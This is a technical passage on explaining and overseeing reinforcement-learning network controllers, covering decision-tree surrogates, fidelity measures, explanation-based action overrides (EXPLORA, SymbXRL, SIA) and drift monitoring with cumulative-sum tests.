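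For example, a policy that always keeps at least ten seconds of video in the buffer provides no examples of what to do with two seconds. If the tree wrongly requests a large chunk and the buffer falls to two seconds, the tree applies the rule it learned for ten. That rule may request another large chunk, causing the video to stall.

Metis therefore runs the tree and checks whether it leaves the path the neural network would have followed. When it does, the network takes over from the new state, and Metis adds the network's actions to the training data. It then refits the tree and repeats the process until the tree stays close to the network's path.

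A telecoms operator would have to do this in a simulator or digital twin, since a half-trained tree should not control customers' connections. The operator also needs to query the policy on any state, which a vendor may not allow.

### Size, agreement and performance

| Policy | Leaves | Same action as the original | Loss in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 200 | 84.3% | Under 0.6% |
| AuTO, long transfers | 2,000 | 93.6% | Within 2% for AuTO as a whole |
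| AuTO, short transfers | 2,000 | No figure, since the output is a number | Within 2% for AuTO as a whole |

These results come from experiments that tested Pensieve on recorded 3G and US broadband traces and AuTO on 16 servers and one switch.

Pensieve's decision tree disagreed with the original controller on about one chunk in six, yet the quality of experience barely changed. Meng and colleagues found that the tree's errors were usually small. The resampling probably also helped by concentrating the remaining errors in states where they had little effect on quality.

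Trees of this size are hard to read. At 30 seconds per leaf, an engineer would need an hour and 40 minutes to read Pensieve's tree and almost 17 hours to read each of AuTO's. Smaller trees may be good enough for an overview, since accuracy varied by no more than 10 percent between trees with 20 leaves and those with 5,000.

The trees also run faster. AuTO's neural network took 62 milliseconds per decision, too long for a 10-millisecond control loop, while the tree took about 2.3. An operator could therefore deploy the tree in place of the neural network. Fidelity would then no longer be a problem, because engineers would be reading the controller itself. The operator would still need the neural network to train the tree, since a tree trained from scratch rarely performs as well.

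### What a readable rule can reveal

The top two layers of Pensieve's tree split on the bitrate of the previous chunk. Lower layers also use the buffer, the recent download speed and the time the last chunk took. An invented rule of this kind might be:

If the last chunk was at 1,850 kbit/s, the recent speed is above 2,900 kbit/s and the buffer holds more than 12 seconds, choose 4,300 kbit/s.

An engineer could see that the rule skips 2,850 kbit/s, which the link could sustain, and picks a bitrate that will drain the buffer. Another rule will then have to lower the bitrate again.

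On a steady 3,000 kbit/s link, the best choice was always 2,850 kbit/s, but Pensieve chose it only 0.4 percent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. Metis's decision tree copied this behaviour. Pensieve also rarely chose 1,200 kbit/s in any of the tests. Meng and colleagues suspect that training kept reinforcing the four bitrates that had earned good rewards, so Pensieve mostly stopped choosing the other two.

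The tree was more useful for correcting the missing bitrates than for finding them, since counting Pensieve's choices would have revealed them and other researchers had already noticed them. Meng and colleagues duplicated the rare records of these bitrates until they made up around 1 percent of the data, then fitted the tree again. On the 3G traces, the new tree outperformed the neural network by about 1 percent on average. Retraining the network would have taken hours or days and might not have worked.

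However, the repaired tree no longer describes Pensieve. Operators benefit from the repair if they deploy the tree, but those who keep the neural network and read the repaired tree as an explanation of it would wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

### Policies with memory

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a tree cannot faithfully capture a policy with internal memory. Such policies use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one decision to the next.

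Suppose a capacity controller of this type gives a slice 20 resource blocks if its queue has been growing and 12 if it has been shrinking. In both cases the queue holds 100 packets and all other current inputs are the same. A tree that receives only the current inputs has to give the same allocation in both cases. If the two cases are equally common, the tree will be wrong in at least half of them, however many leaves it has.

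Engineers can add recent measurements to the tree's inputs, but this works only if the policy's memory contains nothing older than those measurements. Meng and colleagues suggest trees with their own memory as future work.

The Metis paper also argues that operators could easily spot a wrong interpretation because the interpretations are concise. That may be true of a tree's top few layers, but it is hard to believe of a whole tree with 2,000 leaves.

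### Three measures of fidelity

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a surrogate's performance alone does not show how well it matches the original policy. They report performance and agreement separately. For continuous actions, such as transmit power, exact agreement is too strict, so researchers often use the mean squared error,

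MSE = (1/N) · Σ (g(sᵢ) − π(sᵢ))²,

where g is the surrogate and π the policy. The reward ratio is the total reward with the surrogate in control divided by the total with the policy in control.

In an invented example, a slice needs 10, 10, 12, 12 and 20 blocks in five successive states, and the policy allocates exactly those amounts. The reward is 10 points for each state in which the slice gets enough blocks, minus half a point for each surplus block, so the policy earns 50 points.

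| Surrogate | Blocks | Agreement | MSE | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one block too many | 11, 11, 13, 13, 21 | 0% | 1 | 95% |
| Always one block too few | 9, 9, 11, 11, 19 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Wrong only in the busiest state | 10, 10, 12, 12, 15 | 80% | 5 | 80% |

The surrogate that agrees most often with the policy fails when the slice is busiest. Mean squared error cannot distinguish a surrogate that always meets the slice's needs from one that never does. The reward ratio can, but it does not show that the surrogate with a ratio of 95 percent never chose the policy's action.

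### How small errors add up

The example treats the five states as fixed, but in a real network each action affects the next state. If a surrogate is always one block short, unsent data builds up in the queue, and after 100 steps the backlog is 100 blocks' worth of data. If it is one block short or one block over at random, its mean squared error is the same, but most of the errors cancel out, and after 100 steps it would typically be off by about ten blocks.

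In *ORCAID* (July 2026), Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues found large differences of this kind in simulated control tasks. Their method, also called ORCAID, builds trees whose splits can combine several inputs and whose leaves contain formulas instead of fixed actions. They compared it with an ordinary decision tree and two older rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit. The table shows results for a one-legged hopping robot and a cart that balances two linked poles.

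| Surrogate | Robot: MSE | Robot: reward ratio | Poles: MSE | Poles: reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 0.051 | 89% | 0.012 | 103% |
| Cubist | 0.046 | 86% | 0.012 | 69% |
| RuleFit | 0.077 | 85% | 0.043 | 7% |
| Decision tree | 0.056 | 17% | 0.042 | 5% |

On the robot, the decision tree had a smaller error than RuleFit but kept only 17 percent of the reward, while RuleFit kept 85 percent. On the poles, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but very different rewards, though Cubist's result varied a lot between runs, which makes that gap less certain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small deviations compound over time and lead to different trajectories. Error is still informative, because the two surrogates with large errors on the poles both failed badly.

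ORCAID's model of the robot's policy has 720 parameters, compared with 4,238 for the decision tree. But fewer parameters do not always make a model easier to read. A single ORCAID split can be a weighted sum of five measurements, which is harder to interpret than a single threshold such as "delay above 20 milliseconds". The team had six language models rate how clear the surrogates were and left a survey of people for future work.

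### Better control, worse explanation

A surrogate can also outperform the policy it is meant to explain. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tested surrogates on two Atari games and a simulated moon landing. For one landing policy, a decision tree matched 78.0 percent of the policy's actions but earned 45.6 percent of its reward. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, matched 73.0 percent of the actions and earned 198.4 percent of the reward.

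The logistic regression was much better at landing but slightly worse as an explanation. An engineer who judged the original policy by the surrogate's landings would greatly overestimate it. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the policy, but agreement should be the main measure if the surrogate is meant to explain it.

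Reward ratios are also unstable when the original policy earns little. A linear regression scored −1,471 percent on the same landing task. For example, if a policy earns 10 points and its surrogate loses 147, the ratio is −1,470 percent. If the policy earned only 5 points, the ratio would double.

One Ms. Pac-Man policy chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat this result as uninformative.

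### Can people follow the tree?

A decision tree is easy to understand only if its inputs are. In the landing task, one branch fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than a set speed and its rotation is below a limit. In the Atari games, the inputs come from another neural network, and a typical split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Engineers understand the names of telecoms KPIs, which helps unless the controller compresses the KPIs before making its decision.

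Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants, using one game and one tree. Participants had to work out which action the tree would give in four game states. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust on a five-point scale.

The four questions test whether people can follow a tree, but not whether the tree helps them predict the original policy. Someone could answer them all correctly, rely on the tree, and still be wrong about the policy wherever the two disagree. The questions may also refer to a different version of the tree, because they use feature values in the thousands, while the values in the paper's worked example are all below 12.

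An operator could run a more useful test by asking engineers to predict the controller's next action in real network states. Only half the engineers would have the tree, and the test should include some states where the tree mispredicts the controller's action.

### Scoring explanations of antenna tilt

Written explanations are harder to score than trees because they contain no explicit rules. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (January 2026), Terra, Ahmed and colleagues solve this by turning the text into rules. The team, from Ericsson and Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Uppsala University, tested the method on an antenna-tilt controller in a simulation with seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step, the controller tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it alone.

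An engineer can ask, "When will you uptilt?" A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves the matching records. Other software sorts the measurements into levels such as low, medium and high, groups similar records and fills in a sentence template. One answer was that the controller tilts up when interference is below medium, throughput is low, and signal strength, signal quality and the current tilt are all low to medium. The answer then listed alternative conditions. The team also tried having language models write the summaries, but those summaries left out some of the information.

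Terra and colleagues then converted the conditions into rules. They measured how many recorded states the rules covered, how often the rules matched the controller's action, and how much reward the rules earned when used to control the antennas.

| Rules | Same action as the controller | Reward per step (maximum 10) | Reward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels per measurement | 70.4% | 5.44 | 98% |
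| Two levels, older method | 72.0% | 5.27 | 95% |
| Six levels | 78.9% | 4.97 | 90% |
| Six levels, tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 5.05 | 91% |
| Original controller | – | 5.54 | 100% |

The rules that matched the controller most often earned less reward than those that matched it least often. This may be because a few mistakes in critical states can change the outcome, as Terra and colleagues note for their other experiments. The differences could also be partly due to chance, since each simulated episode lasted only 20 steps and the researchers give no margins of error for the rewards.

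A reward ratio of 98 percent can also hide a change in behaviour. The reward gives 0.6 points for adequate signal strength and 0.4 for good signal quality, and the table multiplies the total by ten. Terra and colleagues report that the two-level rules improved the signal-strength part but the total fell, so signal quality must have worsened. An operator should compare each KPI separately before replacing a controller with its rules.

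Terra and colleagues suggest that experts could use the explanations to review a tilt recommendation before it takes effect. Tilt changes slowly enough to allow this review. But even the best rules disagreed with the controller about one time in five, so the engineer should also see whether the rules agree with the recommendation under review. If they disagree, the explanation does not apply to that recommendation.

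### What a fidelity score at release does not guarantee

Suppose a tree matches a controller in 95 percent of ordinary states but only 40 percent of overload states. If overloads make up 1 percent of the test data, the score is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.40 ≈ 0.94.

If a new stadium later raises the share of overloads to 30 percent, agreement falls to about 0.79 even if nothing is retrained. An operator can prepare for this by measuring agreement separately on overloads and other critical states before release. The operator could also reuse Metis's weights in the score, so that a mismatch counts for more when a wrong action would do more harm.

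A retrained policy needs a new tree and a new score. Metis can build the tree in less than a minute, but reading it takes much longer, and its branches may look quite different even if the controller's behaviour has hardly changed. Engineers could save time by running the old and new trees on the same states and reading only the branches where their actions differ.

Operators should store each fidelity score with the measure used, the policy version, and the source and dates of the test states. They also need to keep checking fidelity after release. A score of 0.94 from a digital twin in spring is weak evidence about a retrained controller in a live network in December.

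## SymbXRL and EXPLORA: explanations used to override a controller

EXPLORA and SymbXRL record what happened in the network after each of a controller's actions, whereas Metis builds a decision tree that imitates the controller. Engineers can read these records as an explanation, and software can use them to replace an action before it reaches the network. So far, researchers have tried such overrides only in an emulator and on recorded radio data, with intents they wrote themselves.

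### EXPLORA's graph of actions and effects

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) studied the capacity-sharing controller that *SymbXRL* later used, also in a broadband-first and a low-delay version. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the controller's 90 measurements into nine numbers, and the policy receives only those nine. An explanation of the policy's inputs would therefore refer to numbers that mean nothing to an engineer. Decision trees trained on the nine numbers also predicted the controller's actions poorly, with 19 to 59 percent accuracy depending on the set-up.

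EXPLORA avoids the compressed inputs by looking at what follows each action. It builds a graph in which each node is an action the controller has taken and each arrow leads to the action that came next. Each node stores the KPIs measured 250 milliseconds after the action. In one example, the controller gives 36 blocks to broadband, 3 to sensors and 11 to the low-delay service. At the next step it keeps this split but changes the scheduling rules, so EXPLORA adds a second node. One step later the controller returns to its first action, and EXPLORA adds the new measurements to the first node.

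To summarise behaviour, EXPLORA sorts the steps by whether the controller changed the block split, the scheduling rules, both or neither. It then fits a small decision tree that links these classes to changes in the KPIs. According to the summary, the broadband-first controller keeps the same split to hold the bit rate steady, and changes only the split to reduce the bit rate. Producing the explanations took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 26 hours for SHAP, a common method that scores each input's influence.

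The tree shows which KPI changes tend to accompany each kind of step, but not whether the step caused them. The bit rate may have fallen because a phone had less to download. Engineers should therefore read the summary's "the controller does this to reduce the bit rate" as "the bit rate usually falls when the controller does this".

### Turning numbers into logical terms

The capacity-sharing controller has 31,752 possible actions, so a graph with one node per action can become very large. Duttagupta and colleagues designed SymbXRL to group similar values under logical terms. For example, inc(throughput, Q4) means that throughput has risen and is now in the top quarter of the values seen so far. If each block category covers a range of ten blocks, dec(blocks, C4, C2) could describe a cut from 36 blocks to 14.

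*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) extends these terms to include forecasts. In its worked example, throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s. This 27.6 percent increase is above the 5 percent threshold for a real change, so the first part of the term is "inc". The new value lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles of past values, which counts as "High". The forecast for the next four steps falls from 14.9 to 9.7 Mbit/s, which counts as "Dropping". The result is inc(tput, High, Dropping), which an engineer can read as "throughput has risen to a high level but will probably fall".

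SymbXRL stores the terms for each state and action in a database and counts how often they occur together. It also draws a graph of symbolic actions, with arrows weighted by how often one action follows another. A graph of 180 nodes is enough for the capacity-sharing controller. The explanations are mostly frequencies. For example, one controller that decides which phones to serve had a 58 percent chance of serving as many phones as possible from a particular group, and a 90 percent chance of repeating that choice at the next step.

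Grouping also hides detail. With ten blocks per category, 31 and 39 blocks can look identical, so the explanation would miss a problem that appears only above 37. Smaller categories would reveal the problem but take longer to fill with examples. Jabbari and colleagues found that fewer than three categories made explanations too general, while more than seven prolonged the initial period with too few records.

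### From an intent to a different action

An override system has to receive the controller's command before the base station does. Fiandrino and colleagues run EXPLORA as a separate xApp and configure the platform's message router to send it every command first. EXPLORA then forwards or replaces each command.

SymbXRL overrides the controller through a method called *intent-based action steering*. The operator states an intent in the same logical terms as the explanations. The intent can be a goal, such as the highest possible reward, or a constraint, such as never serving a certain phone. When the controller proposes an action, SymbXRL looks up the actions the controller took in similar past states. It compares the proposal with the intent and with the results of those actions. If a past action fits the intent better, SymbXRL sends that action instead. This differs from the shields in tilt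 control, which block actions that seem too risky.

Suppose an operator wants the highest reward while always giving the low-delay service at least ten blocks. Broadband traffic has just risen into its top quarter, and the low-delay queue is short. The controller proposes 38 blocks for broadband, 6 for sensors and 6 for low delay. The database contains three actions from the same symbolic state, with rewards invented for this example.

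| Blocks for broadband, sensors, low delay | Times used | Average reward | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 6, 6 (proposed) | 40 | 0.62 | No |
| 32, 6, 12 | 25 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 26, 6, 18 | 3 | 0.74 | Yes |

The proposed action breaks the constraint, so the software has to replace it. A rule that picks the permitted action with the highest average reward would send 26, 6, 18, but that average comes from only three results. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.06 for this average and 0.02 for the other permitted action's, so the difference of 0.04 between them could easily be chance. An operator who required at least 20 past uses would get 32, 6, 12 instead.

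When they tested a constraint, Duttagupta and colleagues chose the permitted action with the highest single past reward, which is a weaker guide than the average reward. In this example, the best of 25 results would typically be about 0.90, and the best of three about 0.82. Their rule would therefore tend to favour actions the controller had tried often, because those have had more chances to produce an unusually high reward by chance.

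Both systems also rank actions by their immediate reward, although the controller learned to maximise reward over time. Suppose the controller's action clears a queue, earning 0.62 now and allowing 0.90 at the next step, a total of 1.52. An override that earns 0.70 now and 0.60 next would total only 1.30, but both systems would rank it higher because its immediate reward is larger.

Another weakness of EXPLORA is that it does not look for past states like the current one. It compares the average reward recorded for the proposed action with the reward over the last 10 or 20 steps. If the proposed action looks worse, it searches the actions that have previously followed the controller's last action. An action used mostly at quiet times may have a high average reward but still be a poor choice in a busy cell.

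### What the tests found

Fiandrino and colleagues tested EXPLORA on Colosseum, the wireless emulator that also supplied ADORN's traffic. They recreated seven base stations from Rome with 42 phones and ran each experiment for 30 minutes. In the steering tests, the number of phones sharing the controller's capacity fell from six to five. The median bit rate was 4 percent higher with overrides than with the same controller without them, and the tail of the distribution showed gains of 10 percent.

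For the low-delay controller, the team also replaced actions with ones that had earned a lower reward. This made the longest queues in the low-delay service much shorter and hardly changed the bit rate, so the reward was probably a poor measure of what the operator wanted. An engineer who saw this result should correct the reward, because overriding the controller at every step only hides the problem.

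Duttagupta and colleagues explained the capacity-sharing controller but tested steering only on another one, which schedules phones for massive MIMO, a technology that uses many antennas to serve several phones at once on the same frequencies. At each step, the controller decides which of seven phones to serve, so it has 2⁷ = 128 possible actions. The radio conditions came from indoor measurements with moving phones. Over ten test episodes, steering raised the median total reward by 11.76 percent. The gain was smaller when steering began late in an episode, because less time remained to benefit from it.

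To test a constraint, the researchers banned the controller from serving phone 6 for about 500 steps. SymbXRL replaced each action that included the phone with a past action that did not, and the total reward rose above that of the unrestricted controller. Deleting phone 6 from each action instead made the reward fall quickly, so a crude override can hurt performance. But SymbXRL also steered toward high rewards while it enforced the ban, so the test does not isolate the ban's effect on reward. That would require a comparison with SymbXRL steering for reward alone.

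Steering also helped a partly trained controller. After 68 training episodes, the steered controller ended the test with at least as much reward as an unsteered one trained for 205 episodes. This saved 13 hours and 41 minutes of training. Duttagupta and colleagues did not compare it with a steered, fully trained controller, which would probably have done better still.

| System | Controller | Gain over the same controller without overrides | Rival method on the same task |
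|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORA | Capacity sharing | Bit rate up 4% at the median, 10% in the tail | None |
| SymbXRL | Phone scheduling | Total reward up 11.76% at the median | Metis, 0.07% |
| SIA | Capacity sharing | Total reward up 25.7% | EXPLORA, 1.8% |
| SIA | Phone scheduling | Total reward up 12.0% | Metis, 0.1% |

SIA's advantage over EXPLORA may come as much from its forecasts, which EXPLORA lacks, as from its logical terms. Metis is also a weak baseline here, because it is designed to imitate a controller and not to search for better actions. The size of a gain in reward depends on how the reward weights each KPI, so a 25.7 percent gain does not mean that customers get 25.7 percent better service. Claudio Fiandrino co-wrote all three papers, so their results are not independent of one another.

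None of the experiments involved engineers from a network operator. A demonstration by the SymbXRL team, *Interactive Explanation and Steering of DRL Agents for Massive MIMO Scheduling* (2025), adds a dashboard with a live view of the controller, but this does not by itself show that people make better decisions. Guo, Zhong and colleagues, in *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, recommend controlled studies or field logs to measure whether explanations help operators finish tasks faster and detect more errors. They also warn that human feedback can be inconsistent and too slow for real-time control. SIA's automatic check takes about a third of a millisecond, which fits easily into a near-real-time loop.

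### When the recorded history is out of date

All these systems choose replacements from past records. If interference increases and 12 blocks no longer clear the low-delay queue, the database will still list an average reward of 0.70 for 32, 6, 12, and steering will keep choosing that allocation until enough new results have lowered the average.

The logical terms can also change meaning. SymbXRL and SIA update their categories as new measurements arrive, so "top quarter" might mean more than 20 Mbit/s in March and more than 30 in September. If the database stores only the labels, it will treat two different states as the same. An intent that refers to the top quarter would also change meaning, even if nobody edits it. An operator should use fixed numbers for safety limits.

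Jabbari and colleagues treat bit rate and queue length as things the capacity-sharing controller cannot affect, but both depend on the number of blocks a service receives. A forecast that SIA makes from the controller's usual behaviour may therefore become wrong as soon as an override changes the allocation.

Retraining is riskier still, because the records describe the old policy. In SIA's published algorithm, a proposed action with no record in the current state gets a score of zero. Suppose the retrained controller proposes 34, 4, 12, which would earn 0.80, but the old controller never tried it. SIA compares zero with the recorded 0.70 and sends the old action. The new action never runs and never gets a record, so the same override can happen every time. Much of the old policy's behaviour therefore persists after retraining.

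EXPLORA's results show a milder version of this effect. Overrides reduced the variety of actions by 25 percent with a 10-step comparison window and by 18 percent with a 20-step window. Fiandrino and colleagues see this as controlled exploration, and note that EXPLORA rarely replaced the same action more than three times. Less experimentation may well be welcome in a stable network, but it slows the discovery of better actions after a change.

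The explanation is not an independent check on the override because both use the same records. An engineer who asks why SIA rejected the new action will find that the old action has a good history and the new one has none. This is accurate, but it does not show which action is better now.

Operators can limit the damage by labelling every record with the policy version and turning steering off after retraining until the new policy has built up its own records. Jabbari and colleagues suggest filling an empty database from offline records, which works only if those records come from the new policy. Actions without a record should count as unknown instead of worthless, so the software could let them through unless they break a constraint.

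### What a logged override can teach

A useful log contains the state, the controller's proposed action, the action the network carried out, the result, the intent and the policy version. Without the proposed action, nobody can tell an override from an ordinary decision, and any explanation built from the log would describe the controller and the override software as one policy.

The simplest use of such a log is to find missing constraints. If overrides keep raising the low-delay share from 6 blocks to 12 whenever broadband traffic is high, engineers can make 12 blocks a fixed minimum under those conditions. They should first check why the overrides happened, because a week of faulty measurements could produce the same pattern.

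Overrides can also become training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes several earlier approaches. One treats the human's action as the correct answer for that state. Another penalizes the policy at the moment the person takes over, which avoids assuming that the person's action was the best. A third mixes corrections with the rest of the policy's experience. For a network controller, the penalty seems safer when an engineer acts in a hurry, while a carefully planned correction could serve as an example to copy.

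Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both the human's action and the one it replaced. The training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second, with a weight that aims for

σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_now)),

where Q is the estimated value of an action, a_now is what the current policy would do, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the human's action is worth 8 and the policy's is worth 6, the target weight is 0.88. If further training raises the policy's action to 8 as well, it falls to 0.5. An old correction therefore loses influence as the policy improves, which would also be useful when a telecoms controller is retrained. Mo and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, where a person could watch each movement.

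The override rate can also be a warning sign. If it rises from 5 to 20 percent after retraining, the new policy may be worse, or the records used to judge it may be out of date. A rise without retraining could point to changed traffic or a new intent. The rate takes almost no effort to collect, and although it does not identify the cause, a rise gives engineers a reason to investigate.

The log doesn't include what would have happened under the rejected action, so it is hard to tell whether an override helped. Human overrides are even harder to judge, because engineers tend to step in when a cell is already in trouble. Results after overrides may look worse than results without them, even if every override helped.

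Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, faced a similar problem with 309,435 records from real 4G networks. The operator's tilt rule had left most antennas unchanged most of the time, so there were few examples of moving them. One way to estimate how a new policy would do is to give each record the weight

w = π(a|x)/λ(a|x),

where π is the new policy, λ is the rule that produced the log, a is the action and x is the situation. If the new policy would always tilt an antenna down in a situation where the old rule did so 2 percent of the time, each of those rare records counts 50 times. A few unusual results can then dominate the estimate. The alternative is to train a model that predicts the result of each action. This gave better policies in the team's tests, but its predictions can be wrong for actions with little data. Both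 methods beat the operator's rule on held-out records, though the team did not deploy the new policies in a live network.

An override rule that always rejects an action in a certain state creates a worse gap, because the action's logged probability in that state is zero. The weight is then undefined, and a prediction model has to extrapolate from other states. *CausalSim* (2022) addresses a related bias in video streaming records, where the measurements depend partly on the algorithm running at the time. Its correction method needs data from a randomized trial.

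An operator could run a small trial of this kind by letting one in 20 rejected actions through at random, in cells where a mistake would do little harm. With 400 rejections a day, this would give about 20 results a day. If rewards vary as in the earlier example, a day's average would have a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to detect a difference of 0.08 between the rejected action and its replacement. Actions that break a safety constraint should be excluded from the trial, so their effects have to be studied in a digital twin.

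## Detecting when an explanation no longer matches the policy

A decision tree that matched a controller at release may later stop matching it. To detect this, operators can keep running the tree alongside the controller and count how often the two choose the same action.

Agreement can drop for several reasons, which need different repairs. Fitting a new tree is right when the policy has been retrained, but it would hide the problem if a data feed had broken.

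### Three causes of mismatch

Retraining changes the policy but not the tree, and new traffic can move the network into states where the tree never matched the policy well. Engineers may not know about the retraining, since a vendor's software can start it automatically.

The tree and the policy may also receive different data. Suppose both add capacity when a service's queue exceeds 100 packets, but the policy receives the current queue length while the dashboard that runs the tree receives the average over the last minute. If the queue jumps from 60 to 140, the policy adds capacity at once, but the average takes 30 seconds to reach 100. At four decisions a second, that makes about 120 disagreements, although the tree's rule is correct. Some overrides also count as disagreements if engineers compare the tree with the action the network carried out instead of the one the policy proposed.

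### A test for each cause

At release, engineers can store a fixed set of, say, 10,000 states with the action that each model chose. Replaying these states later shows whether either model has changed. If the policy now gives different actions for the same states, someone has retrained or replaced it. If the tree does, someone has loaded the wrong tree. (A policy that picks actions at random needs a comparison of probabilities, and a policy with memory needs whole sequences of states.)

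Engineers can then compare the tree with the policy on recent decisions in two ways. In the first, they record the exact inputs the policy received and feed them to the tree. In the second, the policy and the tree each use their normal data feed. The table shows how agreement compares with its level at release.

| Old states, same inputs | Recent states, same inputs | Recent states, separate feeds | Likely cause |
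|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Lower | The operator or vendor retrained the policy |
| Unchanged | Lower | Lower | The network has moved into states where the tree is poor |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | The tree and the policy receive different data |

These patterns are not conclusive. A retrained policy might behave as before in all the stored states but differently in new ones, which would produce the pattern in the middle row, so engineers should also check the policy's version number. Two causes can also occur together, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after each repair.

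A short calculation can confirm the middle row. If only the traffic has changed, then

expected agreement = Σ (leaf's new share of decisions) × (agreement in that leaf at release).

In the earlier example of a new stadium causing more overloads, this gives about 79 percent. A measured figure close to that would fit the explanation. A figure of 65 percent would mean that the tree has also become worse within its leaves.

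*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses the policy's average output. Suppose the policy gives a service 10 blocks on average in states that reach a "quiet" leaf and 20 in states that reach a "busy" leaf. Then the busy leaf's share of decisions rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the policy's average there rises to 24 blocks, so the overall average rises from 12 to 17. The method averages over the two possible orders of these changes, and attributes 3.6 of the five extra blocks to busier traffic and 1.4 to the change within the leaf. The paper calls the second part "unexplained" because the tree's structure cannot account for it. If this part grows, the tree is becoming a worse guide to the policy, and a replay can show whether retraining is the reason.

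Replay tests compare single decisions, so they cannot show how the tree would behave in control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree trained to imitate a pole-balancing policy closely tracked the policy's actions on identical recorded states but switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force when it controlled the pole itself.

### Old explanations of retrained fraud detectors

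There is some evidence on how quickly explanations go out of date, though not from telecommunications networks. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied software that flags unusual card transactions. The explanations were lists of the features most responsible for each flag, such as the transaction amount, not decision trees.

Ozechi trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60 percent of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. Between 54 and 70 percent of the features had shifted in each period, but tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. To measure the fidelity of a transaction's explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with typical values and recorded how much the detector's score changed. The score should change a lot if those features matter to the detector.

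The old detector's explanations remained useful for retrained detectors but were consistently less faithful than new ones. Replacing the features in the old explanations had 72 to 77 percent of the effect of replacing those in the retrained detector's own explanations, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing random features. The gap between old and new explanations did not widen over the four periods, so most of the loss in faithfulness seems to come with the retraining itself. This supports producing new explanations after every update instead of waiting for the old ones to fail.

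Fidelity also fell by 9.1 percent from the first period to the last for the detector that Ozechi never retrained. Its feature rankings stayed fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. An engineer who checked only whether the explanations looked the same could have missed the decline.

Ozechi concludes that fidelity needs its own monitoring because detection scores do not show when it declines. The experiment only partly supports this recommendation. The unchanged detector's accuracy also fell, by 24 percent on the main measure, so anyone monitoring accuracy would already have known that something was wrong. Ozechi also tested only one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

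*FMMO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models in use, tracks the stability of explanations together with an estimate of the model's performance. Stability may help detect changes in the inputs, but it is a poor substitute for fidelity, because a decision tree that nobody refits stays perfectly stable however much the policy changes.

An explanation can also change when its fidelity barely changes. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple models to a fixed classifier using slightly different samples of census data. Shuffling the values within each column changed the top-ranked feature in 20 percent of cases, and drawing a new sample from the same data changed it in 8 percent. The error in imitating the classifier hardly changed in either case.

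### A surrogate outside its training range

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices from areas in the middle 80 percent of the income range, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. Eshbaugh tested both on the poorest and richest tenths of areas, which were not in the training data.

Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always giving the network's average prediction.

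| Homes | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle incomes | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest incomes | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For low-income homes, fidelity fell by more than half although neither model had changed. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network behaving much less linearly there. The measure may account for part of the drop, because fidelity also falls if the network's predictions within a group are more alike.

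On high-income homes, the surrogate matched the network as well as before, but the network's error rose by 79 percent, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network. On low-income homes, the network was nearly as accurate as on familiar ones. Engineers who judged the network by the surrogate's fidelity would have trusted it on the high-income homes, where it did worst, and distrusted it on the low-income ones with little reason.

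### A monitor that adds up disagreements

An operator can measure fidelity continuously by feeding the policy's inputs to the tree and recording whether the tree and the policy choose the same action. Suppose they agree on 95 percent of decisions at release, and engineers want an alarm if agreement falls to 90 percent. The capacity-sharing controller in *SymbXRL* and *EXPLORA* acts every 250 milliseconds, which would give four comparisons a second.

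A *cumulative-sum test* suits this task because it adds up small signs of change over time. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, gives the version for yes-or-no observations. The sum starts at zero, and after each comparison

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where xₜ is ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.693, if the models disagree and ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.054, if they agree. Each step reflects how much likelier the observation is at 90 percent agreement than at 95. A single disagreement raises the sum by 0.693, and 13 agreements in a row bring it back to zero. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a long good period does not build up credit that would delay a later alarm.

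The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. Four comparisons a second make about 2.42 million a week. Setting the threshold to the natural logarithm of that number, 14.7, keeps false alarms to an average of no more than about one a week.

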